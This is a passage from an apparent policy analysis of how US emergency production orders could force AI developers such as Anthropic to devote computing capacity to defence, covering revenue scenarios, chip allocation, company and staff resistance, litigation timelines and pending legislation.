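The assumption about commercial growth matters most. If other sales quadruple to $324 billion instead of doubling, the same $18 billion is only 5.3% of total revenue. Quadrupling in two years would be slower than Anthropic's recent revenue growth, which was about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

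### A 1942-style order for computing power

None of the scenarios includes an AI equivalent of the ban on civilian cars. If an allocation order reserved half of the developer's 3 million H100-equivalents for defence, the defence share of its capacity would be at least 50% as soon as the order took effect. The developer could free those chips by cutting off some commercial users.

Actual use would rise much more slowly, because GenAI.mil's requests would keep only a tiny fraction of those chips busy. To use the rest, the military would need to run large numbers of agents or a heavy task such as searching software for weaknesses. Most of the reserved chips would be in commercial data centres that can't hold secret data. Such an order would make sense mainly if the government wanted to train its own frontier model or keep others from using the chips.

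### Why growth could be much slower

Anthropic's purchases of short-term computing suggest that commercial customers already want more than developers can supply. A rated order would protect a developer from damages claims by the customers it delayed, but some of those customers would switch permanently to a rival. A developer that expects this has good reason to offer the government a small service quickly and resist a large one.

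Companies can also refuse on principle, as Anthropic did in February, though a rival may then take the work, as OpenAI did. Staff are harder to replace, and the Act, which binds companies, can't stop an engineer from resigning. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which led to today's Maven system, and Google let the contract end. An attack on the United States would probably weaken such resistance, while an unpopular war abroad could strengthen it.

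A developer that fights a 30-day emergency order in court may win only after the emergency has passed, unless a judge blocks the order at the start. In April 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to keep production going during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. The two Anthropic cases each took roughly six months to reach a main ruling. Court rulings are also hard to predict, even for good lawyers. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, expected the designation to fail, but an appeals court upheld one of the two versions.

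Congress can slow growth by doing nothing, because the Act would then expire and new AI programmes would have no money. Congress may also narrow the Act. H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would extend the Act to 2031 but allow Title I orders only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also limit control of civilian distribution to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Even with the full extension, an allocation order for chips would run out about six months before the end of the two-year scenario.

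The December budget talks could raise or lower the share. Rosenberg and Rainey reported that Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that would give the Pentagon new money, including for munitions, but could block funding for offensive operations against Iran. Such a deal could fund more military AI while removing one of the main reasons to buy it quickly.
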